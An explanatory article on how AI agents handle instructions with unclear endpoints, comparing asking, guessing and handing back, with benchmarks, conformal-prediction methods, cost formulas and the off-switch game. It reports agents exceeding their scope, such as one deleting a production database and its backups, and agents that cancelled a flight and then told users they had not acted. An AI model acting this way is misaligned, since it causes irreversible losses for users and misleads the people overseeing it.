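# How AI agents should handle unclear endpoints: asking, guessing or leaving the final step to the user

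## What an underspecified endpoint is

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, buying goods, calling other software or moving a robot. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves things out, often including how the task should finish. An instruction has an underspecified endpoint when it names a task the agent can do, but several different results would fit the words and the user wants only one of them.

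A delivery drone told to leave a parcel "at the house" has an underspecified endpoint, because the porch, the driveway and the back garden are all at the house. The drone can't easily take the parcel back once it has dropped it from the air. Amazon tries to settle the spot beforehand by having customers confirm a delivery point in the front yard, backyard or driveway on their first order. The drone also hovers at about 13 feet and checks the area for people, pets and vehicles before it releases the parcel. A badly placed drop can still ruin the goods. Sataua (2026), in *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars to the skies*, describes a drone that reached the right home in Richmond, Texas, but dropped the package into the swimming pool.

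An instruction to an office agent to "save the report" doesn't specify a folder, and may also leave out the file name and what to do with last month's version. The decisive action is writing the file, especially if it overwrites another. The user may lose a minute searching for the new report, or may lose the only copy of the earlier one. Similar gaps have done far more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent was reportedly working in a staging environment, a test copy of a live system. The instruction did not confine it to that copy, and it deleted the company's production database and the backups.

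In the last task, shopping, an instruction like "Order more coffee" leaves open the brand, grind, quantity and seller, and placing the order commits the user to one choice of each. If the order is wrong, the user loses money or has to return it. TechSpot reports that the retailer Target's terms require customers to pay even if a shopping agent picks the wrong items, though the normal returns policy still applies. One person Fortune (2026) interviewed said there are no standards yet for who is liable when an agent buys something the user did not intend.

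### Endpoint, committing action and terminal state

The *endpoint* is the exact final state that a task should reach, such as a file in a certain folder or a completed order for two bags of a certain coffee. "Exact" needs some care, because users generally accept a small range of results. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiNav*, a system that steers drones to a delivery spot from a verbal description, make this explicit. For each task they mark by hand a region G* of acceptable positions in three-dimensional space, and they count the task as a success if the position p̂ that the system settles on lies inside it:

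p̂ ∈ G*

An instruction is *underspecified* when it leaves out information needed to fix the endpoint the user wants. An endpoint here is a region, and any point in it will do. An underspecified instruction fits several regions, but the user would accept only one. In the *CoFiNav* tasks, by contrast, the description picks out a single region, and the drone has to find it. The drone can do that with a camera, but a camera cannot reveal that the user prefers the back door.

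A *committing action* fixes the endpoint and is hard to undo. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents hold back when they should, uses a related idea. It sorts software tools into lookup tools, which only read, verify tools, which check a condition, and commit tools, which change something. Of the 541 tools in its test environments, 176 were commit tools. Not every call to a commit tool is a committing action. Saving a draft under a new name changes the disk, but the user can easily delete the draft. Overwriting the old report is a committing action because the old version is hard to recover.

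The *terminal state* is the state a run has reached when it ends. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a method for removing details from test tasks, records it as a list of the checkpoints the run passed or failed, and compares the lists from repeated runs. Given the task "save the report", one run might put the file on the desktop, another might put it in a shared folder, and a third might overwrite last month's version, and all three would finish without an error message.

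### Missing information, several readings and poor execution

A missing detail is easy to confuse with ambiguous wording. *Order more coffee* is missing a detail because it gives no quantity. "The report" is ambiguous if two reports are open on the screen, because the agent has to choose between them. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls a request ambiguous when it is unclear which problem the user is posing, and underspecified when the problem is clear but information needed to solve it is missing. That definition was written with cases such as medical diagnosis in mind, where the missing fact is about the patient. It fits endpoints less well because the missing fact is usually a preference of the user's.

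Not everyone separates the two. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a query underspecified whenever the query and its context together don't determine the intended sequence of actions, whatever the reason. Many real instructions also have both faults. "Send the report to the team", an example from Pu and colleagues, omits the channel, and "the team" may mean more than one group.

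Still, the distinction matters in practice because the repairs differ. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents cope with faulty instructions, classifies missing values as flaws of parameter and unclear wording as flaws of expression. The agent has to ask for a missing value, but when the wording is unclear it can list the possible meanings and let the user pick.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, one sound and one flawed, and gave credit only if the model completed the sound version and held back on the flawed one. Sixteen of the models did better when a parameter was missing than when the requested action was ambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, handled 69.4% of the missing-parameter pairs and 33.3% of the ambiguous-action pairs. These results point against the claim in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that ambiguity is easier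 to detect because the competing readings are there in the request. The two categories contain different tasks, with only 30 to 39 pairs in each, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a second reading is easy to miss once the first seems natural.

Poor execution is a different failure, in which the request is clear and the agent gets it wrong. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes an investor, Matt Smith, whose agent put four cartons of 18 eggs in a grocery cart although his shopping list had no eggs on it. The request was clear, so better handling of vague instructions would not have helped.

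An underspecified endpoint and poor execution can lead to the same result. If a drone drops a parcel in a pool, it may be that nobody specified a dry spot, or that the drone missed the spot it was given. An experiment by Ji and colleagues helps to distinguish the two failures. They gave coding agents maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository, and varied the wording while keeping the environment fixed. When the instruction fully named its target, the agent still touched a wrong object in 9.6% of the runs in which it acted. With the vaguest references, the figure was 75.1%. The 9.6% is closer to a measure of poor execution, though some of those instructions were vague in other ways. The increase comes from the missing target. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, with confirmation prompts switched off.

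### Why the end of a task differs from the middle

An agent can do nearly all of a task correctly and still produce a useless result. The drone in Texas carried the right parcel to the right address, and only the last few yards went wrong. The same can happen in software tasks. Pu and colleagues removed details from office tasks in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, and gave the agents nobody to ask. GPT-5.2, a model that OpenAI has since replaced, passed 66.0% of the checkpoints on average but completed only 33.8% of the tasks, even though a task counted as completed if one of three attempts succeeded (pass@3). Missing details don't explain the whole gap, since the same model with full instructions passed 82.4% of checkpoints and completed 61.5% of tasks. The failed checkpoint also wasn't always the last one.

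A later step also tends to expose an error made in the middle of a task. If the agent reads the wrong column of a spreadsheet, the totals may fail to add up, and it can go back. If it puts the finished report in the wrong folder, no later step reveals the mistake. Research on drone routing has largely defined success in a way that overlooks errors at the end, since, as Wang and colleagues point out, it generally treats the task as complete once the drone reaches the designated location.

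*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that premature tool actions on vague instructions may lead to irreversible mistakes. The last action is often, though not always, the one that can't be undone. Liu and colleagues describe a request to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Agents cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then reported that the rebooking had failed, which left the user with no flight. Here the committing action came in the middle of the task, and the agents recognised the problem too late to prevent it. In 115 runs, 2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back, it took the critical action and then told the user that it had not gone ahead.

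### Gaps that do not matter

Most instructions leave out a great deal, but the user often does not care, so an omission is not always a defect. Any dry corner of the porch may do for the parcel. If the household has bought the same coffee every month for a year, "order more coffee" leaves little open. This is why *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* treats underspecification as relative to context, since the same query can be complete in one setting and incomplete in another.

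Pu and colleagues allow for this with a class of "benign" gaps, which agents reliably fill without help. When they deleted contextual details from a small group of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, still succeeded on 91.7% of them, and being able to ask a user did not improve the result. When they deleted rules and thresholds from other tasks, the same model succeeded on only 36.7%. The number of missing details is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will have trouble. The important questions are whether the possible endpoints differ in a way the user would mind and how much harm a wrong one would do.

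### Asking, guessing and handing back

An agent that notices an open endpoint can ask the user a *clarifying question* to settle which endpoint they want, such as "Which folder should the report go in?" The question may request a missing value or offer a short list of options, and the agent waits for the answer before it commits to an endpoint. The question can also come long before the task. Amazon asks customers to confirm a delivery point on their first order, then uses it for later orders unless they choose another.

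An agent can also make a *best guess*, picking an endpoint without asking, from context, convention or known preferences. It might reorder the coffee the user bought last time, or put the report beside the previous one. *See&Say* (2026) describes a drone system that does something similar, using its camera to propose alternative drop zones when the planned one is occupied or unsafe. A guess can also take the form of a default. In a 2025 case that Futurism reported, a customer named Daniel Munez had accepted the drop-off spot that Amazon preselected. The drone set the box down near the pool, and the air from its propellers pushed it into the water. An agent may or may not tell the user what it guessed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, separates those that state an assumption and proceed from those that show no sign of having recognised a gap. The second group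 also settle on one of several possible endpoints, but without having weighed the others.

The remaining option is *handing back*, in which the agent prepares the task up to the committing action and leaves that action, or its approval, to the user. Smith's agent, for example, filled the grocery cart and Smith checked out. An agent might also draft a report, propose a location and wait for the user's approval before overwriting anything. An agent that hands a task back has done the preparation and tells the user which step is left, so stopping early is not enough. Ji and colleagues use the label "defer" for runs in which an agent only analyses, plans or reports a trial run, or stops without a clear question. Liu and colleagues found that agents held back without a clear refusal or question in 17.8% of the runs where they should have held back.

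## How an agent notices that the endpoint is open

An agent must notice that an instruction names no folder before it can ask where a report belongs or choose a folder carefully. Nothing in an ordinary run makes it notice. The agent's model produces each action from everything in its context, and a half-finished task usually makes some next action look natural, whether or not the user wants it.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, measured this pull by removing the task. They took moments from the middle of runs in three text-based test environments: ALFWorld, which simulates household chores; ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science tasks; and WebShop, an imitation online store. They kept the history and current observation, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and told the model that it could either act or ask for clarification.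 GPT-5.6-Sol, which OpenAI has since replaced, acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. Some responses in the experiment included an acknowledgment that the task was missing, followed by an action anyway.

Whether the agent acted depended largely on how strongly the scene suggested a next step. When an agent has picked up a book and walked to a shelf, only one step seems to remain. In ALFWorld situations like this, GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object, destination or procedure. So the model did react to an open choice, but it tended to miss that the endpoint was open when the surroundings made one look settled. The test is harsher than ordinary use because users don't send agents the task "xxxx", and an agent can undo most moves in a simulated kitchen. In WebShop, though, once the agent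 has selected every option, the page suggests a purchase, which can be harder to undo.

The coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested on maintenance instructions also reacted only weakly to vagueness. They acted in 70.9% of runs when the instruction fully named its target and in 59.5% when the reference was vaguest. They acted almost as often when the operation was broad or irreversible (64.0% of runs) as when it was contained (65.5%). Since agents don't reliably stop on their own, researchers have tried building the check into the agent.

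### Checking a tool call for values the user never gave

A software agent acts by calling tools, and a tool call has values to fill in. An alarm needs a time, a file-writing tool needs a path, and a checkout tool needs an item and a quantity. If neither the user nor the context supplies a value, the agent has found a gap, which is often the endpoint itself.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, studied what people leave out of instructions and how models respond. Ten volunteers wrote 1,000 instructions for 100 real online services. Of the faulty instructions, 56.0% lacked key information and 11.3% could refer to more than one thing. The rest contained errors or asked for something the tools could not do. The researchers then built a benchmark, Noisy ToolBench, by introducing the same four faults into 200 sound instructions. They found that models tend to invent missing values,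 and they attribute this to training on next-token prediction, which teaches models to fill in whatever comes next.

Their remedy, Ask-when-Needed, has the model read the instruction and the tool's documentation before each call, check whether it has every value the tool needs, and ask the user for any that are missing. It must not make the call until it has them all. On tasks with missing information, GPT-4o asked the expected question 52% of the time under ordinary step-by-step prompting and 90% with the added check. OpenAI's o3-mini went from 0% to 78%. Both models are long out of date, but o3-mini's initial 0% is striking because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length.

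The check finds only gaps that correspond to a blank in the form. If a checkout tool sets the quantity to one by default, "order more coffee" leaves no blank, and the agent buys one bag without considering the quantity. A coding agent that types commands into a terminal has no separate blanks to inspect. A request can also be unclear when every blank is filled, because "the report" fills the blank for a file even when two reports are open. In tasks with several possible referents, GPT-4o asked the expected question only 18% of the time without the added check and 80% of the time with it.

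Most models asked few unnecessary questions. GPT-4 averaged 0.16 irrelevant or repeated questions per task with missing information, but Gemini 1.5 averaged 5.34 when combined with a method that searches through many possible plans.

### Scoring the candidate endpoints

An instruction can also allow several endpoints when no part of it is missing. "Put the yellow block next to the green bowl" names the object and the landmark, but the block could go in front of the bowl, behind it or on either side. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) had the robot list the possibilities and ask if more than one remained plausible. Much of the later work on robots starts from their method, KnowNo.

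A language model reads the instruction, a few examples and a text description of the scene, then writes candidate next steps labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each letter counts as its confidence in that option. Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids a distortion, because a sentence's probability depends on its length.

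Those confidences are unreliable on their own, since a model may give 0.9 to answers that are right only two times in three. KnowNo corrects for this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how low an option's confidence may be before the robot can safely drop it. Someone first collects N calibration cases, meaning situations in which the right option is known. Each case gets a score equal to 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly. The user chooses an error allowance ε. The method sorts the scores and takes the one in position

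k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is q̂, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q̂.

Suppose there are nine calibration cases, with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and the user allows a 20% error rate. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score is 0.75, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. It is then given a new instruction and assigns three possible spots confidences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two spots meet the threshold, so it asks the user to choose between them. If the eighth score had been 0.65, the threshold would have been 0.35, only one spot would have met it, and the robot would have acted without asking.

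This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth-smallest old score, in which case the right option is among those the robot keeps.

Tasks with several steps need an adjustment because each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent. Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one case and score it by the model's lowest confidence in the right option across all steps. The robot then applies the same threshold at every step.

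### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees a success rate over many new tasks, provided that they come from the same source as the calibration cases and that the person answers questions correctly. The guarantee doesn't apply to each kind of task separately, so a delivery robot could meet its 80% target overall and still fail on most back-garden requests, if those are rare.

The 80% is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With only nine cases, about one set in a hundred would give a real rate of 46% or lower. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and set a stricter threshold so that the guarantee holds for 99% of calibration sets. Labelling the 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks.

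The guarantee holds even when the model's confidence is inaccurate. GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E whatever they contained, but the method still reached its target by asking for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L, the Google model used in the main experiments. With a worse model, the robot asks the user more questions but is no less reliable.

A new setting breaks the guarantee. If the calibration cases come from one office kitchen and the robot moves to a family home, the new scores no longer belong in the same ranking as the calibration scores, and the threshold may be too high or too low. A new user with different habits can have the same effect, even in the same room.

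The method can also fail when the right option is not on the list. Option E is meant for this case and lets the person say what they want. But E's score has to reach the threshold, like any other option's. If a drone's model gives 0.9 to the front porch and almost nothing to E, the drone releases the parcel without asking, and a customer who wanted it left with a neighbour gets no chance to say so. The calibration accounts for such misses only if they were about as common in the cases used for calibration as they are in use.

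The guarantee also covers only the choice of plan. It assumes that the text describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out the plan. In the office-kitchen trials, the plan was right 87% of the time, just above the 85% target, but the robot physically completed only 76% of the tasks.

### How well scoring has worked

In simulated tasks with blocks and bowls, KnowNo came closest overall to its 85% target. The other methods missed it by more as the instructions became more ambiguous, and they did worst on spatial instructions like the one about the green bowl. At some success rates, KnowNo needed up to 24% less human help than a simpler method that adds up the raw confidences until they reach the target.

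KnowNo completed 74% of tasks, against a target of 75%, on a real robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's partly hidden preferences. The same robot completed 38% without help. But KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, so the user could seldom leave it unattended.

Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) argue in *Introspective Planning* that success and help rates hide some of these problems. A robot told to bring a soda might keep Coke, Sprite and an apple as options. KnowNo's measure counts this as a success because the set includes the drink the user wants, even though the robot will then foolishly offer an apple as a choice. They therefore also measure *over-asking*, the share of unambiguous tasks on which the robot is uncertain, and *overstepping*, how often the robot is wrong when it is certain.

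One method gives the model worked examples of how to reason about ambiguity. For each of 400 tasks, people mark the valid options and a model writes an explanation of why they are valid. For a new instruction, the program finds the three most similar tasks and gives the model their explanations before it judges the options. The explanations can show, for instance, that "place the bowl in the microwave" looks open but has only one valid option if one of the two bowls is metal.

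With GPT-4 Turbo, an 85% target and conformal prediction in both systems, KnowNo had an over-asking rate of 51.3% and an overstepping rate of 35.3%. The system from Liang and colleagues reduced these to 6.4% and 21.6%. When they dropped conformal prediction and let the model name the valid options directly, over-asking fell to zero and overstepping to 3.8%. That version carries no guarantee, so a developer has to choose between a system that did well on 200 test tasks and a weaker one with a known error rate. Newer models than GPT-4 Turbo may change this trade-off.

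A single confidence score also mixes different reasons for doubt. In October 2025 Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed CURE, which estimates three things separately: whether the instruction is clear, whether the task resembles those the system has seen, and how likely the plan is to succeed. To judge familiarity, they train one small neural network to imitate another whose random settings never change. The imitation is good on tasks like the training tasks and poor on strange ones, so its error serves as a measure of strangeness. The total uncertainty is

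U = 1 − α₁(1 − α₂A)p + α₃S

where A runs from 0 for a clear instruction to 1 for an ambiguous one, p is the expected success rate, S is the strangeness of the task, and the three weights are 1, 0.6 and 30.

CURE's scores tracked actual success better than KnowNo's. On the tabletop tasks, the rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.635 for CURE and 0.302 for KnowNo. On the kitchen tasks, KnowNo reached 0.336 and CURE 0.454, or 0.466 in a version that uses a language model to judge whether the instruction is clear. KnowNo produces a set of options rather than a score, so Yin and colleagues used the probability of its top option. This leaves out the conformal step and makes the comparison somewhat unfair to KnowNo. On the kitchen tasks, just asking a language model whether the instruction identified one object and one place reached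 0.433, which accounts for most of CURE's advantage. CURE also needs new training for each set of tasks, and nobody has yet calibrated its scores against real success rates.

CURE adds its estimates together, so its final number can still mislead an agent deciding whether to ask. For a familiar task, S is close to zero. An ambiguous instruction with a 90% expected success rate then gives U = 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, and a perfectly clear instruction with a 36% success rate gives the same value. A question would help only in the ambiguous case.

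Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates the two kinds of doubt. At every step, the model writes down how incomplete the request is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how confident it is in its next action. It asks only when the incompleteness score reaches 0.5. The method needs only a prompt, whereas KnowNo needs the probability of each answer, which most commercial model services do not provide.

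Matsnev tested the method on household and shopping tasks, half of them with details removed. Some household tasks left out the destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". He measured detection with *F1*, the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's questions that responded to incomplete requests and the share of incomplete requests that led to a question. Averaged over five models, F1 was 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.455 on the shopping tasks, about 0.28 higher on each than with a single confidence score.

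GPT-5.1, since superseded, asked for clarification on 48.4% of the incomplete household requests but only 10.5% of the incomplete shopping requests. The wording of the requests probably explains much of the difference. In "Put a mug somewhere", the word "somewhere" makes it obvious that the location is missing, while a request for a shirt under a certain price seems complete even though it gives no colour.

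Agents that did the extra self-assessment also succeeded slightly less often, averaging 27.0% across all the models and tests, against 28.6% for agents that reported one confidence score and did not carry it forward. Matsnev found failed runs in which the agent spent most of its reasoning debating whether the request was complete and gave little thought to the action.

### Sampling several plans and comparing where they end

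If the model's stated confidence is hard to get or hard to trust, the program can run the model several times and see whether the results agree. Ren and colleagues tested a version of this as a comparison method, prompting the model 20 times with different examples and counting how often it chose each option. The counts worked well when the robot could ask for only a little help, but they took 20 times the computation. In some scenes the model never chose the right option, so that option got a probability of zero and was excluded however cautious the robot was set to be.

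An agent can notice an open endpoint by comparing the final states its plans would reach. If two plans take different steps but save the report in the same folder, the difference doesn't matter. Plans can also be identical until the last line and then save the report in different places. If 12 of 20 plans save it in the shared folder and 8 on the desktop, the instruction has probably left the location open. In a test environment, researchers can run each plan to the end and reset everything afterwards. A working agent has to stop each plan before the action that commits the change, or run it on a copy, to avoid repeatedly overwriting the real report.

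Matsnev rules out sampling for most live agents because taking 20 samples at each of 30 steps requires 600 model calls. An agent that sampled only before a committing action would need 20 calls. It would notice the open endpoint late, but still before doing any damage.

Agreement among the samples is weaker evidence than disagreement. All 20 plans may put the file in the Documents folder because the model usually does, even if this user keeps reports elsewhere. But plans can also diverge because the task is hard. Input clarification ensembling, a variant that Matsnev describes, deals with this by varying the request. The program writes several completed versions of the instruction, such as one that names the shared folder and one that names the desktop, and checks whether the answers change. If they do, the missing detail matters to the result.

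### Giving detection to a separate agent

Most of what an agent sees during a coding task, such as files to read and errors to fix, pushes it towards the next edit. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster describe a system in which one agent works on the code and a second watches the record of the run for signs that the request was incomplete. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of real software problems, after removing details from the problem descriptions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair resolved 69.4% of tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

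A blog post, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), gives further figures from the paper's June revision. An agent that could not ask questions resolved 54.8% of tasks, and one with the full description resolved 70.4%. The two-agent system resolved 69.4%, closing nearly all of that gap. It asked on 68.8% of tasks. It resolved 76.9% of the tasks where it didn't ask and 66.0% of those where it did, which suggests that it mostly refrained from asking when it could do the task without help. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, also resolved 69.4% but would be much more tiring to work with. It asked on 87% of tasks and put an average of 8.71 questions to the user, while Claude averaged about three on the tasks where it asked.

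A second agent also adds model calls, and the extra computation may account for part of the gain. Dividing the work still makes sense, because a suggestive context led the model to act in the "xxxx" experiment, and an agent that only looks for gaps has no edit to make.

### Noticing a gap and resolving it

*Ambig-SWE* (2025), another coding benchmark built from incomplete problem descriptions, separately tests whether an agent detects that something is missing, asks a question aimed at it, and uses the answer. An agent can fail at any of these steps. In Noisy ToolBench, the added check raised GPT-4o's rate of asking the right question on missing-information tasks by 38 percentage points, but its correct tool calls rose only from 48% to 58% and its correct final answers from 34% to 36%. o3-mini's correct final answers rose more, from 16% to 52%.

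The clearest evidence comes from DiscoBench, a benchmark for agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, took 211 questions, most of them in Chinese, that require a chain of searches, and planted 463 ambiguities along the way. A simulated user supplied a clue when the agent asked about one. The researchers ran each model with a neutral prompt and again with a warning that the question might be ambiguous. On average over ten models, the warning raised detection F1 from 45.3 to 64.9, but the share of questions answered correctly rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. The models differed widely, as these examples show:

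| Model | Detection F1, neutral prompt | Detection F1, with warning | Correct answers, neutral prompt | Correct answers, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.5 | 75.6 | 40.8% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9 | 68.9 | 39.8% | 38.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42.4 | 71.0 | 29.4% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 16.0 | 51.8 | 12.3% | 14.6% |

Claude Opus 4.7, which has since been superseded, as has Gemini 3.1 Pro, became much better at finding the ambiguities but slightly worse at answering the questions. This is partly because about 40% of the questions contained three ambiguities, and an agent that resolves each one with a probability of 0.8 resolves all three only 51% of the time. The searches were also hard even without the ambiguities. When Tao and colleagues removed them, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 81.0% of the questions correctly and MiniMax-M2.7 only 42.9%.

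Models that asked more often did not necessarily ask more useful questions. With the neutral prompt, Qwen3.6-Max asked 0.07 questions per task, and 89.5% of its clarifications moved the search forward. MiniMax-M2.7 asked 0.61 questions per task, but only 60.7% of its clarifications did so.

Models were also more likely to notice a problem when the question contained a false statement, probably because the search results contradicted it. They had more trouble when several people or things fitted the description, or when the question didn't give a standard for choosing among them. An open endpoint is one of these harder cases, because if the agent saves a report in the wrong folder, nothing it can see will show the mistake.

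Some agents ran several searches at an ambiguous point, which usually means they had already found more than one candidate, and then picked one without asking. They got past that point 51.9% of the time, slightly less often than agents that guessed straight away, at 56.5%. Agents that searched and then asked got past it 93.4% of the time. The agents chose when to ask, and the simulated user always had a decisive clue, so a real user would probably help less. Even so, the agents that searched and then guessed appear to have had evidence that something was unclear, but they still did not ask.

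## Choosing between asking, guessing and handing back

An agent can notice that an endpoint is unclear and still respond badly, as the search agents did when they found several candidates and picked one without asking. The right response depends on how likely the agent's best guess is to be right, how much harm a wrong endpoint would do, and how much of the user's time it would take to ask or to hand back the final step.

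### Comparing the expected costs

Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, and L the loss if the task ends at the wrong endpoint. A question costs the user c in time and attention. Even after an answer, the agent reaches the wrong endpoint with probability e, because the user may misread the question or the agent may misread the reply. Handing back costs the user d, the effort of checking the agent's work and taking the last step. The expected costs are

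guessing: (1 − p)L

asking: c + eL

handing back: d

and the agent should choose the cheapest. All the costs have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time. Suppose a question costs one minute, handing back costs two, and 2% of answers still lead to the wrong endpoint.

| Task | p | L | Guess | Ask | Hand back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a report, folder unclear | 0.70 | 10 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 | Ask |
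| Save a report, usual folder known | 0.95 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2 | Guess |
| Overwrite the only copy of an old report | 0.95 | 200 | 10 | 5 | 2 | Hand back |

The agent is equally confident in the last two tasks, but it should guess in one and hand back in the other, so it can't choose correctly based on confidence alone.

With these values of c, d and e, an agent facing a loss of 10 minutes should guess if p is above 0.88 and otherwise ask. Once L exceeds (d − c)/e, which is 50 minutes here, handing back is better than asking, because the expected loss from the 2% risk of a misunderstanding is then more than the extra minute that handing back takes. At a loss of 200 minutes, the agent should guess if p is above 0.99 and otherwise hand back. If a mistake would lose less than a minute, the agent should never ask, however unsure it is.

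### What the comparison assumes

The formula holds only if handing back removes the error. If the user approves a wrong endpoint with probability h, the expected loss from handing back is d + hL. In the overwriting example, handing back is then the best choice only if h is below 1.5%. A user who approves without looking could easily exceed that rate, which would make asking the better choice.

The formula also assigns the same loss to every wrong endpoint. If the losses differ, the agent has to multiply each one by its probability and add them up, and the most likely endpoint may no longer be the best guess. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user wants the old report overwritten and a 40% chance that they want a new file. If overwriting the report by mistake has a loss of 200 and creating an unwanted file has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 80 for overwriting and 0.6 for creating a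 new file.

L has to include the later consequences of a mistake. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step limits the corrections available later, so it affects the rest of the task. When an agent cancels a flight before it has found a replacement, the loss is the whole trip. But if the user will see the mistake and can easily fix it, L is only the effort of fixing it.

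Finally, the formula holds only if one question settles the matter and the user is there to answer it. Pu and colleagues tested some agents that had nobody to ask, and even an available user finds a question more disruptive at some moments than at others.

### Value of information and Horvitz's thresholds

Ignoring the time the question takes, asking improves on guessing by (1 − p − e)L. This is the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves if the agent learns a fact before acting. In the task with the unclear folder it is 2.8 minutes, which justifies a one-minute question. When the agent knows the usual folder, it is only 0.3 minutes. The concept goes back to 1960s decision theory, in particular Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. By a standard theorem, free information never has a negative expected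 value, because a rational agent can always ignore it. The expression above can be negative only because it assumes the agent follows the answer even when its own guess is more reliable.

In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this reasoning to an office assistant. His program, LookOut, read an email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If q is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting is

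q × u(act, wanted) + (1 − q) × u(act, unwanted)

and the other two options have similar formulas. Each one is a straight line when plotted against q, and the points where the best lines cross give two thresholds.

Let q be the probability that the user wants help. Suppose acting scores 1 if they want help and 0 if they don't, doing nothing scores the reverse, and asking scores 0.8 either way. The expected score is then q for acting, 1 − q for doing nothing and 0.8 for asking. The program should therefore do nothing if q is below 0.2, ask if it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act if it is above 0.8. The threshold for acting rises when the user is absorbed in other work, because an unwanted calendar window does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because a missed chance to help does more harm. LookOut let users set the scores, or just the two thresholds.

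Horvitz's third option, doing nothing, leaves the user with the whole task, whereas an agent that hands back prepares the task and leaves only the final step. LookOut came close to handing back even when it acted, because it drafted the appointment and left the user to correct and save it. When it couldn't work out the hour, it opened the calendar at the relevant week. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain. Because the user still had to save the appointment, a wrong guess did little harm, so LookOut could reasonably act on weaker evidence than a program that sent out invitations by itself.

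### Why deferring has value

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give a formal reason for an agent to leave the final decision to a person. A robot is considering an action with value U to a human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

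Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the expected value and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4. A rational human would allow the action only if it were good, so waiting is worth 7, and Δ is 7 − 4 = 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds for the same reason as the theorem about free information, since the human's decision reveals whether U is positive. As the robot becomes more certain, it has less to learn and Δ shrinks to zero.

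Δ also shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses correctly with probability r, waiting in the example is worth 7r − 3(1 − r), or 10r − 3. This is 6 when r is 0.9, but only 4 when r is 0.7, which is no better than acting at once. When the possible gain and loss are equal, deferring is better than acting only if the human is right more often than the robot's own best guess.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general version for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

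Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

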